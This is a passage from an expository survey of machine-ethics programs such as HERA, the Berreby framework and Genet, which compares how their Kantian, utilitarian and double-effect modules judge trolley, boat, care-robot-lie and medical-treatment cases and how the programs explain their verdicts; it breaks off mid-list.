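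Singh's program follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim is immoral if it defeats itself when everyone acts on it. Because each maxim includes a goal, the program can distinguish lies from jokes. A lie succeeds only if somebody believes it, and nobody would believe a statement that everyone used to deceive. A joke, however, can amuse people who know it is false.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a more detailed derivation. Karli considers borrowing travel money from Jan with a false promise to repay it. The proof needs three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The test then has three steps:

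1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. In that world lenders believe no promises, so a promise does not bring in money.
2. Karli also wills to act on her own maxim there, which commits her to the belief that her promise does bring in money.
3. These two commitments contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The contradiction is different for a policy of never helping anyone. People cannot stay alive without help, and they must be alive to will anything. Olson uses this difference to separate perfect duties, such as never making a false promise, from imperfect duties, which require an action only sometimes and to some extent. Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle is less flexible than an imperfect duty because it requires the agent to benefit the most people every time.

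Olson criticises Lindner and Bentzen for relying on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The suicide case supports this criticism, because the module permits the suicide if the modeller makes relief from pain Bob's goal and records it as good for him. But Olson's method also depends on judgement. Olson accepts that a murder may pass if it is described as destroying a collection of cells. The background facts are also too strong, because the practice of promising survives occasional lies. Olson says the logic still needs a way to express "few" and "most".

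A universal-law test would be harder to add to a multi-theory reasoner than Lindner and Bentzen's module, which uses the same actions, consequences and equations as the other modules. The test needs facts about an imagined world in which everybody behaves as the agent does, and a causal agency model of one situation does not contain those facts.

### The Good and the Right in the Berreby framework

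In the Berreby framework, the model of the Good assigns a weight to each event, and the model of the Right can use the weights to judge actions. The user can define the Good through rights, values, or both.

Under the rights version, an event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good otherwise, so it is never neutral. This version implements what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights. Under the values version, an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. In the group's medical example, leaving 65 patients unchanged adds 65 to a treatment's score under a right to life and nothing under helpfulness. This difference is enough to change which treatment is best under act utilitarianism.

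For each good or bad aspect of an event, the program multiplies the number of people involved by the weight of their group and the weight of the right or value. The event's weight is the total for its good aspects minus the total for its bad ones. For example, if children have a group weight of 2 and the right to life has a weight of 3, an event that kills four children has a weight of −(4 × 2 × 3) = −24. Someone has to choose these weights, which Berreby and colleagues say is nontrivial. They present their method as an introduction to the many ways of doing it.

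The model of the Right contains five consequentialist rules and three duty-based ones.

| Rule | An action is impermissible if |
| --- | --- |
| No purely detrimental actions | it has a bad consequence and no good one |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another action |
| Benefits versus costs | the weights of its consequences add up to less than zero |
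| Act utilitarianism | another action has a higher total weight |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a general rule, and all the actions under that rule together have a total below zero |
| Code of conduct | it causes something that the code prohibits, here a killing |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it causes an event that involves a person and is not its aim |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, it produces a good event by way of a bad one, or its total is below zero |

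Only the code of conduct and the Kantian rule work without a model of the Good. Berreby and colleagues class double effect as duty-based, but a model of the Good is still needed to determine which effects are bad and whether the good ones outweigh them. Their version of double effect is also less strict than HERA's, because it doesn't require the agent to intend something good and it accepts actions whose effects total exactly zero, where HERA requires more than zero. HERA's module forbids a bystander from diverting a trolley from one person to another, while the Berreby module permits it.

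### Rules that compare options and rules that test each one alone

Berreby and colleagues distinguish relative rules, which require comparing an action with its alternatives, from independent rules, such as a code of conduct, which do not. They class least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism as relative. They say that a relative rule yields a unique permissible action, although this is true only if there are no ties.

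Rule utilitarianism fits the relative group badly. In the philosophical theory, the best rule is the one that would have the best consequences if people generally followed it. The code instead adds up the weights of all the listed actions that fall under a rule and treats them as impermissible if the total is below zero, without comparing one rule with another. In the medical example, the three treatments all fall under the rule "uncertain cures" and have weights of −5, 5 and 20 when helpfulness is the value. The total is 20, so all three are permissible, including the one that kills more patients than it cures. If someone added a fourth treatment with a weight of −30, all four would be impermissible.

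In HERA, the utilitarian and Pareto modules compare options, while the modules for duty, do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect and the basic Kantian test judge each option alone. The utilitarian and Pareto modules always permit at least one option, because any finite list has at least one option with the highest total utility and at least one that no other option dominates. A module that judges each option alone may forbid or permit all of them.

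However, comparing options does not guarantee that any of them is permissible. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel define a principle, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids a plan if it ends in a harm that some other plan would have avoided. In the trolley case, each option leads to the death of someone who would have lived under the other, so the principle forbids both.

Judging each option on its own can also lead a module to permit avoidable harm. Suppose the trolley could also go down a third, empty track. The utilitarian module would then forbid sending it towards the one person. HERA's double-effect module would still permit this, because its five conditions don't involve the empty track. The traditional doctrine requires a proportionately grave reason for accepting the harm, and it is hard to see what that reason could be if the bystander could have saved everyone.

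### Storing a theory as a data file

Rautenbach and Keet describe a theory in a data file instead of writing it as a test. The file is in XML, a common text format for structured data. Their model, Genet, has three layers. The top layer lists the fields needed to describe any ethical theory. The middle layer fills in some of them for four base theories: utilitarianism, egoism, Christian divine command theory and Kantianism. The bottom layer describes the version of a theory that a particular person, family or company holds.

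The fields include:

- whether the theory judges actions by their consequences (true or false)
- which kinds of beings count morally: humans, other animals, nature or other sentient beings
- on whose behalf the machine reasons
- how much weight a request keeps if the person making it is drunk, drugged or grieving, as a percentage
- a collection of principles, each of which labels one thing as good or bad and specifies whether it applies to the agent, to others or to everyone
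- whether users may add principles, remove them, do both or do neither

Utilitarianism has five principles, one for each level in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. A user who doesn't value love may delete the principle for it. Egoism applies the same five principles only to the agent. Divine command theory merges the first four of the Ten Commandments into a principle against blasphemy and omits the last because it prohibits a desire, not an action. Users may add principles to this theory but not remove any, which allows for differences between denominations, while nobody may change the Kantian principles.

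Theories in this format are easy to exchange and adapt to individuals, unlike HERA's formulas. But the Kantian file contains little more than two labels, "universallyWillable", marked as good, and "mereMeans", marked as bad. Another program has to work out whether either label applies to an action, and Lindner and Bentzen, Singh and Olson devote their papers to that problem. The utilitarian file likewise has no rule for adding up satisfaction across people.

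The labels in a single file can be compatible with opposite conclusions about the same case. In one example, an alcoholic named Mia is drunk and orders her care robot to bring another drink. Rautenbach and Keet argue that a Kantian robot would be wrong to refuse, because it would be using Mia as a mere means to its own end of healing her. The refusal is permissible by Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, because its goal is Mia's health, which benefits her.

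### Checking an encoding against the theory

A module can run without errors and still misrepresent the theory it is named after. To test for this, Singh listed eight properties that an encoding of Kant's universal-law formula should have. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, an obligation on one person should apply to everyone, and the system should be able to prohibit both natural acts, such as killing, and acts that depend on a convention, such as promising. Singh then used the Isabelle proof assistant to look for a proof or a counterexample for each property.

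Singh compared three encodings. The plain logic of obligation, without any Kantian rule, had none of the eight properties. A formalization based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 work had two, and Singh's own had all eight. The last score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because Singh chose the properties and checked the system against them while building it. Singh still found an error with this method that a reader might have missed. Maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" made the whole system inconsistent, so Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal.

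Similar checks work on HERA and the Berreby framework. The tester picks a case where the theory gives a reasonably clear answer and compares that answer with the module's verdict. The verdicts in this table follow from the published definitions.

| Module | Test case | Module's verdict | What the encoding leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HERA, Pareto | A painful injection would cure a patient; the alternative is to do nothing | Both permissible | Persons. The patient is better off overall with the injection and nobody is worse off, so an economist would say that it dominates |
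| HERA, double effect (2017) | The death on the side track happens to provide an organ that saves a stranger, which the bystander did not foresee | Throwing the switch is forbidden | Whether the agent intended to use the harm |
| HERA, Kantian | The care robot lies to Mr Smith for the sake of his health | Permissible | Deception and consent |
| Berreby, Kantian | A treatment cures 99 patients and leaves one unchanged | Forbidden | Whether the action uses the person at all |

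The care-robot result is the most serious, since Kant is famous for opposing lying. The lie affects Mr Smith and serves the robot's goal, so it treats him as a means. But the goal is his own health, which is enough for the module to classify the lie as also treating him as an end. Kant objected to false promises because the victim cannot agree to such treatment, and nothing in the model represents agreement. Lindner and Bentzen's model of a false promise does not contain a promise either. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and keeps it forever, and the model would look the same if he had stolen it. Lindner and Bentzen say they did not aim for a correct interpretation of Kant, so these problems count against the module's name more than against their work, but a user who sees "Kantian: permissible" in a verdict table will probably not know about that disclaimer.

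Missing facts cause a different kind of error, and its direction depends on the program's default verdict. In the Berreby framework, an action is permissible unless the program can show otherwise, so the program is more likely to permit an action if the modeller forgets to list a harm. Olson chose the opposite default, under which a maxim is impermissible unless the program can prove it permissible. A tester can delete facts from a case one at a time and see how the verdicts change.

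Repeating a paper's own examples is also worthwhile because it can expose errors in the printed code. In the code that Berreby and colleagues printed, double effect refers to the benefits-versus-costs rule as "benefitsCosts", but that rule is named "benCosts", so the proportionality condition never applies. In the medical example, the printed code would permit the Alpha treatment, which kills 20 patients and cures 15, while the published results list it as forbidden when helpfulness is the value. The code that produced the results was presumably correct, but anyone who retyped the printed version would get a weaker version of the doctrine without any error message.

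Some cases can't serve as tests because philosophers disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the problem of closeness among the criticisms of double effect. Someone who pushes the big man off the footbridge could say that they intended only for his body to stop the trolley, and that his death was a side effect. HERA's footbridge model rules out this excuse by using a single value, "dead on track", for both the body's position and the death. If a modeller splits it into "body on track" and "dead", only the body's position is needed to save the five. The death is then a side effect, and the double-effect module's only remaining ground for forbidding the push is the negative utility that the modeller gave to pushing.

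## Running the modules and comparing their verdicts

Once a modeller has filled in the shared causal model, running the modules takes some addition and a few logical checks. The published cases are small enough to work through by hand. Working through the boat case shows that the reason for the verdict differs from the published explanation.

### HERA on the trolley, the boat and the lie

Lindner and colleagues ran three modules on the runaway trolley, the overloaded boat and the care robot that lies to Mr Smith. The numbers in the utilitarian row are the total utilities.

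| Module | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the person overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian principle | permissible (4) | forbidden (−4) | permissible (2) | forbidden (−4) | permissible (4) | forbidden (−5) |
| Principle of double effect | permissible | not applicable | permissible | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto principle | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |

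In the boat case, throwing the biggest person overboard kills one person and saves three, so the total is −1 + 3 = 2. If the crew refrains, everybody drowns, which gives −1 − 3 = −4. The lie produces a false belief and good health, which gives −1 + 5 = 4. Not lying leaves Mr Smith unhealthy, which gives −5, and the model assigns no value to the absence of a false belief.

The Pareto module permits refraining in the trolley and lie cases because each option has a bad consequence that the other avoids. In the boat case, throwing dominates refraining because its only bad consequence is the death of the biggest person, who also dies if the crew refrains.

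Double effect forbids only the lie, which fails only the fourth condition because the false belief is the means to Mr Smith's health. The lie meets the other conditions because it has no negative value itself, the robot intends the health and not the false belief, and the total is positive. A modeller who assigns the −1 to the lie instead of the belief gets the same verdict from the first condition, which requires the act itself to be good or neutral.

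People may also find the trolley harder than the boat. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, predicted that a dilemma would seem harder if the utilitarian and Pareto modules disagree about it. They showed 60 people pairs of dilemmas and asked which decision was more difficult, given the aim of saving lives. The trolley was harder than the boat for 44 people, and the boat was harder for 16. In a third dilemma, which has the same structure as the trolley, doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. This dilemma was harder than the boat for 38 people, and the boat was harder for 22. When it was paired with the trolley, 30 people chose each.

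This study only weakly supports the HERA group's claim that disagreement between the two modules marks the difficult cases. The 38–22 result is borderline, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 5.2% of the time. Participants saw only one dilemma on which the modules agree, so something else about the boat dilemma could explain the difference. When they then rated difficulty from 0 to 100, the ratings did not differ significantly.

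The "not applicable" entries are less settled than they look in the table. Lindner and colleagues explain that double effect cannot evaluate refraining, but a few paragraphs later they call refraining permissible under double effect, both for the switch and for the lie.

If refraining is permissible, the care robot may choose not to lie. If double effect does not apply to refraining, the module has ruled out the lie without approving anything else, and a program that acts only on "permissible" verdicts would have no option it could choose. Calling refraining permissible fits the doctrine better, because double effect is about when an agent may cause harm, and in these models an agent who refrains causes none.

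### Why double effect permits throwing someone overboard

The boat verdict is surprising because throwing a person into the sea to save the others looks like using a harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues noticed the apparent conflict with the fourth condition and answered that the throw is not a but-for cause of the death. That is true in their model but irrelevant to the fourth condition, which concerns whether a bad consequence causes a good one, in this case whether the death causes the other three to survive.

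In this model, the biggest person's death (c2) does not cause the three to survive. The three die exactly when the boat sinks (c3 := c1), and the boat sinks exactly when the crew refrains from throwing the biggest person overboard (c1 := not a1). If the crew throws the person but the program forces c2 to be false, as if the person had found a plank to hold on to, the boat is still light enough and the three still live. A different definition of cause would not change this, because nothing in the model depends on c2.

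The definition of cause does affect the fifth condition, which adds up the utilities of what the action causes. Under the but-for test, the throw causes only the survival of the three, worth +3. Under Halpern's definition or the NESS test from *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, the throw also causes the death, so the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. Both sums are positive, so the throw is permissible either way. With only two people in the boat, the verdicts would differ. The but-for sum would be 1, which passes, but the sum under the other two definitions would be 1 − 1 = 0, which fails because the condition requires more than zero.

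A comparison in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, also supports the verdict. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who steers towards one man to avoid five, with a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob. If the man on the track survives, the driver has no reason to kill him, whereas if the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill the innocent man. The crew resembles the driver, since its plan works just as well if the biggest person survives by swimming.

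But the crew does need the person out of the boat, and HERA's model has no variable for being overboard. A modeller could add one, o, with o := a1 and c1 := not o, and give it a utility of −1 because being thrown into the sea is itself a harm. If the program forces o to be false, the boat sinks and the three die. That makes a harm the means to their survival, so the principle of double effect forbids the throw.

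Another of Foot's examples illustrates the problem of closeness and shows why someone might insist on that variable. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and the people trapped behind him can escape only by blasting him out with dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Being thrown into the sea is less closely connected to death than being blown up, though perhaps not by much if the boat is far from land.

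### Three experimental treatments

Berreby and colleagues tested their eight rules on a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Each treatment has these results for every 100 patients:

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |

Under Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The doctor always aims to cure.

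In the first run, the model of the Good contains one value, helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. All patients count equally, so a treatment's total is its cures minus its deaths. The totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma.

| Module | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No purely detrimental actions | permissible | permissible | permissible |
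| Least bad consequence | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Benefits versus costs | forbidden | permissible | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | forbidden | forbidden | permissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Code of conduct (no killing) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
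| Double effect | forbidden | permissible | forbidden |

Three of the rules permit exactly one treatment, and each permits a different one. The least bad consequence rule compares only the worst result of each treatment, the deaths, so it permits Alpha, the only treatment that kills more patients than it cures. Act utilitarianism permits Gamma because it has the highest total. Double effect permits Beta, since it rejects Alpha for having a total below zero and Gamma because its deaths are a means to cures.

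The doctor in Gamma relies on the deaths in a way that the boat's crew does not, because if the 30 patients survived the drug, 30 others would not get the organs they need.

The code of conduct and the Kantian rule both forbid all three treatments. The code forbids them because every treatment kills someone. The Kantian rule would forbid them even without the deaths, because the model records "no effect" as an event that involves the unchanged patients and is not the doctor's aim.

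The model also doesn't include the option to withhold treatment. A doctor who followed either of these two rules would have no permissible option, although the obvious response to three lethal drugs is to prescribe none.

### Replacing helpfulness with a right to life

Berreby and colleagues then changed only the model of the Good, replacing helpfulness with a right to life. Leaving a patient unchanged doesn't violate this right, so it counts as good, and each unchanged patient now adds 1 to the total.

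| Model of the Good | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 15 − 20 = −5 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Right to life | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The order is reversed, and the utilitarian choice moves from Gamma to Alpha. Four of the 24 verdicts change, all of them in these three rows:

| Module, under the right to life | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
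| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits versus costs | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect | permissible | permissible | forbidden |

The act utilitarian module uses the same code in both runs, so "the utilitarian verdict" means little unless we know what the module adds up. Under the right to life, each patient who survives counts +1 and each who dies counts −1, so the total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths. Curing a patient therefore counts the same as leaving them ill but alive, and the treatment with the fewest deaths always has the highest total, even if it cures nobody.

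An inert pill that left all 100 patients unchanged would therefore score 100, higher than all three drugs. But if a modeller added "give no treatment" as an action and listed no events for it, it would score 0, lower than all three, although the patients would be no worse off than with the pill. Under this theory of the Good, the verdict can depend on how the modeller represents a lack of change.

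### The drone dilemma and undetermined verdicts

A theory may apply to a case whose description lacks the information needed to use it. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) has a separate verdict, "undetermined", for this situation. Its test case is a military drone on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens a strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which keeps the civilians safe but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. It can instead destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

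| Module | Block the missile | Carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian, no ranking of humans and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, humans ranked above goods | permissible | forbidden |
| Deontological | permissible | permissible |
| Double effect | forbidden | depends on the test of proportionality |

The utilitarian module in this system compares the two options' good facts, then their bad facts, without using numbers. It permits an option only if it is preferable on both counts. Human safety and military goods belong to different fields, so without a ranking of the fields, neither option is preferable and both verdicts are undetermined. Ranking humans above goods resolves this, but, as Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking ignores amounts, so a minor injury would outweigh the loss of any number of factories. The deontological verdicts don't help choose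 between the options, because the modeller assumed that both decisions are good in themselves.

HERA's utilitarian module would never return "undetermined" for this case, because it uses whole-number utilities, and whoever chose them would already have decided how many injuries count as much as a factory. The Berreby framework tends to return "permissible", its default, when information is missing. "Undetermined" also differs from HERA's "not applicable". More information can settle an undetermined verdict, but double effect doesn't apply to an agent who causes nothing, whatever else is learned about the five people on the track.

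Double effect forbids the drone from blocking the missile because the drone's destruction counts as the means of protecting the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues doubt this result, since people might well expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. The verdict depends on a causal link from the drone's destruction to the civilians' safety, which they wrote into the model by hand. HERA's but-for test would not support that link. If the drone blocked the missile and somehow survived, the civilians would be just as safe, so its destruction is a side effect.

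The verdict on carrying on depends on how the module tests whether the harm is proportionate. The modeller specified that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. Under one test, every bad fact needs at least one good fact to which it is proportionate. Saving the factory meets this requirement, so the drone may carry on. Under the other test, every good fact needs at least one bad fact that is proportionate to it. Keeping the drone intact has none, so carrying on is forbidden. The second test is hard to defend because an extra benefit can make an option impermissible. Carrying on would pass if saving the factory were the only benefit.

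Bonnemains and colleagues also apply double effect to doing nothing, which HERA's table leaves out. In the footbridge case, their module forbids pushing the big man because the push is a bad act and his death is a means of saving the five. It also forbids doing nothing because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life saved, which leaves the agent with no permissible option.

### Reading a verdict table

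When modules agree on an option, a reader can first check whether they could have disagreed. In HERA, the Pareto module permits every option that the utilitarian module permits, as Kuhnert and colleagues point out. If another option dominated it, that option would have a higher total utility. So the two modules' permissions to throw the switch are not independent support for it. Similarly, the Berreby version of double effect contains the benefits-versus-costs rule, so whenever that rule forbids a treatment, double effect does too. Anyone who counts verdicts to reach a decision would count the same reason twice.

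When the modules disagree, the next step is to find the condition that fails. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a case in which the answer surprised the developers. They used the double-effect module of their system Juno, a new implementation of HERA, in a model of a smart home. The house is on fire at night, and the home must turn on the lights so that people can see to leave. The model gives the lights a value of −1, for the resources they use, and people's safety a value of +10. The module forbids the evacuation because the lights have a negative value and are a means to safety.

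Dennis and Fisher lean towards attaching the −1 to the use of resources, as a further consequence of the lights being on. Using electricity helps nobody to escape, so it is not a means. This would not be enough in the simplified model they print, because the third condition, that the agent intends something good, also fails. The evacuation is intended to make people leave the house, and the model gives a positive value to being safe but not to leaving. Listing every failed condition before changing the model is useful, since repairing one may not change the verdict.

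The last step is to change one input at a time and run the modules again. If all 50 of Gamma's cures came directly from the drug, double effect would permit Gamma under helpfulness, and no other verdict in the table would change. The transplants are therefore the only reason double effect forbids Gamma.

Numbers can be varied in the same way. With helpfulness as the value, the medical model treats a death as exactly as bad as a cure is good, although Berreby and colleagues describe the disease only as harrowing and difficult to live with. Suppose that a death counts k times as much as a cure. The totals become:

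- Alpha: 15 − 20k
- Beta: 30 − 25k
- Gamma: 50 − 30k

Beta's total falls below zero once k is greater than 1.2, and double effect then forbids all three treatments. Act utilitarianism chooses Gamma until k reaches 3.5, then switches to Alpha, and never chooses Beta. The double effect verdict is much more sensitive here to the modeller's choice of k, even though double effect may look like the more principled of the two rules.

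A program can also vary the circumstances. Dennis and Fisher used a model checker, which searches through every possible run of a system, to try to verify that the smart home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or by night. People can see without the lights during the day, so testing only the daytime case would have missed the problem with the lights. This kind of check is only possible if someone can state the correct verdict in advance, which is easy for a house fire but not for a trolley problem.

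## Explaining the disagreement to a user

A verdict table shows a user that double effect forbids the care robot's lie and that utilitarianism permits it, but not why. To explain a verdict, a program has to trace it to the conditions and facts that produced it. The HERA group first did this with stored sentences, which its robot IMMANUEL spoke aloud. It later used a logical method that identifies the facts behind each verdict.

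### Stored sentences for failed conditions

HERA returns each verdict with a list of the conditions that the action meets or violates, according to Lindner and colleagues. IMMANUEL is a 3D-printed head that can move its eyes and jaw. Its software uses the principle and the verdict to choose a sentence pattern from a database, along with movements that make the robot look as if it is thinking. The lie violates the fourth condition of double effect, so IMMANUEL says that this principle does not allow lying because it would use a bad means.

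This is fast and points to the right condition, but the sentence doesn't identify the bad means or what it is a means to. A user who sees nothing wrong with the lie can't tell from the sentence that the false belief is the problem.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

In 2019, Lindner and Möllney published a method that finds the particular facts behind a verdict. It relies on two ideas from logic, which a simple rule can illustrate. Suppose a museum admits anyone who has a ticket and either a passport or a driving licence.

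- A prime implicant is a set of facts, joined by "and", that guarantees the result and contains nothing superfluous. The museum's rule has two: "ticket and passport" and "ticket and licence". Having all three also guarantees admission, but one of the documents is superfluous.
- A prime implicate is a set of facts, joined by "or", at least one of which must be true if the result is, and which contains nothing superfluous. The rule again has two: "ticket" on its own, and "passport or licence".

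A sufficient reason for a verdict is a prime implicant that is true in the situation, and a necessary reason comes from a prime implicate. If a necessary reason is false, the verdict changes. Lindner and Möllney add a third kind, a necessary part of a sufficient reason, which they adapted from the philosopher John Mackie's account of causes. For example, a visitor with a ticket and both documents has two sufficient reasons for admission. The ticket is the most useful single fact to mention because it is part of both reasons, and without it the museum would turn the visitor away.

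HERA finds these reasons in five steps:

1. It writes out the module's formula for the chosen option. If the module forbids the option, HERA uses the negation of the formula.
2. A solver lists every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the formula. HERA discards impossible combinations, such as those in which one consequence is both good and bad.
3. HERA reduces each combination to the smallest parts that still guarantee the formula. The parts that are true in the situation are the sufficient reasons.
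4. It repeats the process on the opposite formula and negates the results, which gives the necessary reasons.
5. It looks for necessary reasons that are contained in a sufficient one.

The formula that produces the verdict also produces the explanation, so nobody has to write the reasons separately, and they can't contradict the verdict. They can still explain it poorly, as the example of the lie shows.

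### Reasons for and against the lie

The action-based duty module permits the lie if the modeller assigns the negative value to the false belief and zero to the lie itself. Its formula has one part, that the action is not bad, which is the sufficient reason, the necessary reason and the necessary part. In the sentence form that Lindner and Möllney use, HERA's explanation would be that lying is permissible because lying is not morally bad. This is accurate, but it only restates the zero that the modeller entered.

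The do-no-harm module forbids the lie. Lying has four consequences: the false belief, motivation, exercise and health. Only the false belief is bad. The one sufficient reason for forbidding the lie is therefore that the false belief is bad and lying causes it. Both parts of this reason are necessary, because the module would permit the lie if the belief were harmless or if lying did not cause it.

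Together, these reasons explain the disagreement. The two modules use the same facts, including that the lie causes a bad belief, but the duty module ignores consequences. If the modeller moves the −1 from the belief to the lie itself, the verdicts swap: the duty module forbids the lie because the lie itself is bad, and do-no-harm permits it because it has no bad consequences. A user who heard only the reasons would not learn that the modeller's placement of the −1 determines which module forbids the lie.

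Double effect gives a more informative explanation. Its sufficient reason for forbidding the lie has three parts: the false belief is bad, health is good, and the false belief causes health. Only the first and third parts are necessary. If health were not good, the robot would no longer intend anything good, and the lie would still be forbidden because it would fail double effect's third condition. A good explanation would therefore say that the lie is forbidden because it achieves its purpose through a harmful false belief.

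The necessary part is most useful when there are many sufficient reasons. Do-no-harm permits the robot to refrain from lying, although Mr Smith then stays unhealthy. Refraining leaves four things true: no false belief, no motivation, no exercise and no health. For each of the first three, HERA can cite either that it is not bad or that refraining does not cause it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sufficient reasons. The only fact all eight share is that refraining does not cause Mr Smith's poor health, so HERA can leave out the rest.

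The utilitarian module also permits the lie, but the logical language in the 2019 paper can't express why. It can state that a consequence is good, bad or neutral, but it can't compare the total for lying, 4, with the total for refraining, −5. A utilitarian verdict depends entirely on that comparison, though Lindner and Möllney say they aren't always looking for explanations that refer to alternatives.

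### When more than one reason is enough

Suppose Mr Smith is fond of the robot and the threat of the junkyard also distresses him. The lie now has two bad consequences, and either is enough for do-no-harm to forbid it. Philosophers call such a case overdetermined. The two sufficient reasons, one for each harm, have no fact in common. The necessary reasons are all "or" statements, for example that the false belief is bad or the distress is bad. No necessary reason is contained in a sufficient one, so this case has no explanation of the third kind.

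This matters because a user may act on the explanation. If HERA cites only the false belief, the user might look for a way to motivate Mr Smith that still distresses him but doesn't deceive him, which do-no-harm would also forbid. Lindner and Möllney found the same problem with a lever that kills two people. They treated it as proof that necessary parts do not always exist and recommended using the other two kinds of reason in such cases.

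To avoid misleading the user, a program could list at least one fact from every sufficient reason. In Mr Smith's case, it could report that the false belief and the distress are both bad. The user would then see that the verdict won't change unless both harms are dealt with.

The 2019 program could also be slow. It explained do-no-harm verdicts quickly, but explaining a double-effect verdict took several minutes on a desktop computer, even in a trolley case with one person on each track. The program listed every prime implicant, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney planned to use faster algorithms. IMMANUEL's stored sentences were cruder, but a robot could use them in conversation.

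Their method also ignores what the listener already knows. Someone who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death is a reason at all, a question Lindner and Möllney left open. They also discuss the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "I visit you because visiting is not bad" would be a strange thing to tell the friend, who would hope to hear that the visitor cares about them. HERA can't generate that reason because none of its modules refers to care or friendship.

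### Comparing the robot's plan with the user's

People often ask why a robot did one thing rather than another, and a contrastive explanation compares the two. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) applies this to plans made of several actions. The user suggests a change to the robot's plan, and the program generates an explanation that compares the changed plan with the original. If Mr Smith's daughter asked why the robot had not lied to him, a contrastive answer under the principle of double effect would be that her plan uses a harmful false belief to improve his health and the robot's plan does not.

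This format suits utilitarian and Pareto verdicts because they depend on the alternatives. Users can also choose the comparison that puzzles them, so the program doesn't have to predict which of many reasons they want.

Krarup and colleagues examined contrastive and non-contrastive explanations as ways of understanding the ethics of a robot's plans, and ran a user study. An experiment can score understanding because the researchers know which principle the robot is using, but they have no correct answers to score against when the question is which principle it ought to use.

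### Do people notice the conflict themselves?

The HERA group suggested that a robot should ask for help when its modules disagree, which assumes that people also find those cases hard. Kuhnert and colleagues found only weak support for this when they compared the trolley case with the boat case. They had also modelled a second case like the boat, in which the military can shoot down a hijacked airplane before terrorists crash it into a populated area. The passengers die either way. They left this case out of the experiment, so it would be useful to include it in the larger, better balanced replication they called for.

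Research outside machine ethics supports the same idea. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people solved moral dilemmas while doing a demanding second task. When utilitarian and deontological considerations favoured different decisions, people were less confident and found the decision harder. The second task did not weaken this effect, which suggests that people notice the conflict without much deliberate thought. Because the studies tested this particular kind of conflict, they support the general idea more than the specific comparison with the Pareto module.

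Neither set of experiments showed people the verdicts of several modules. The experiments suggest when a robot might usefully stop and explain, but not whether the explanation would help.

### Discussing the lie with IMMANUEL

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people talk to IMMANUEL about whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with whatever the participant thought, and finally asked for a justification. At the start, people who leaned towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones. This difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation.

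The conversation may therefore have led some people to reconsider how sure they were. The robot expressed doubt, disagreed and asked for reasons in the same conversation, so it is unclear which of these mattered. It is also unclear whether anyone's judgment improved, because becoming less certain helps only people who were too certain.

Utilitarian and deontological participants argued on both sides of the question. In the published version, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen concluded that social robots need more fine-grained representations of moral reasons. A follow-up study shows what is missing. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had IMMANUEL tell 30 students about four dilemmas that its robot "colleagues" had faced. One was the lie to Mr Smith, for which the students gave 22 different arguments. The most common were:

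- The lie is useful (9 mentions).
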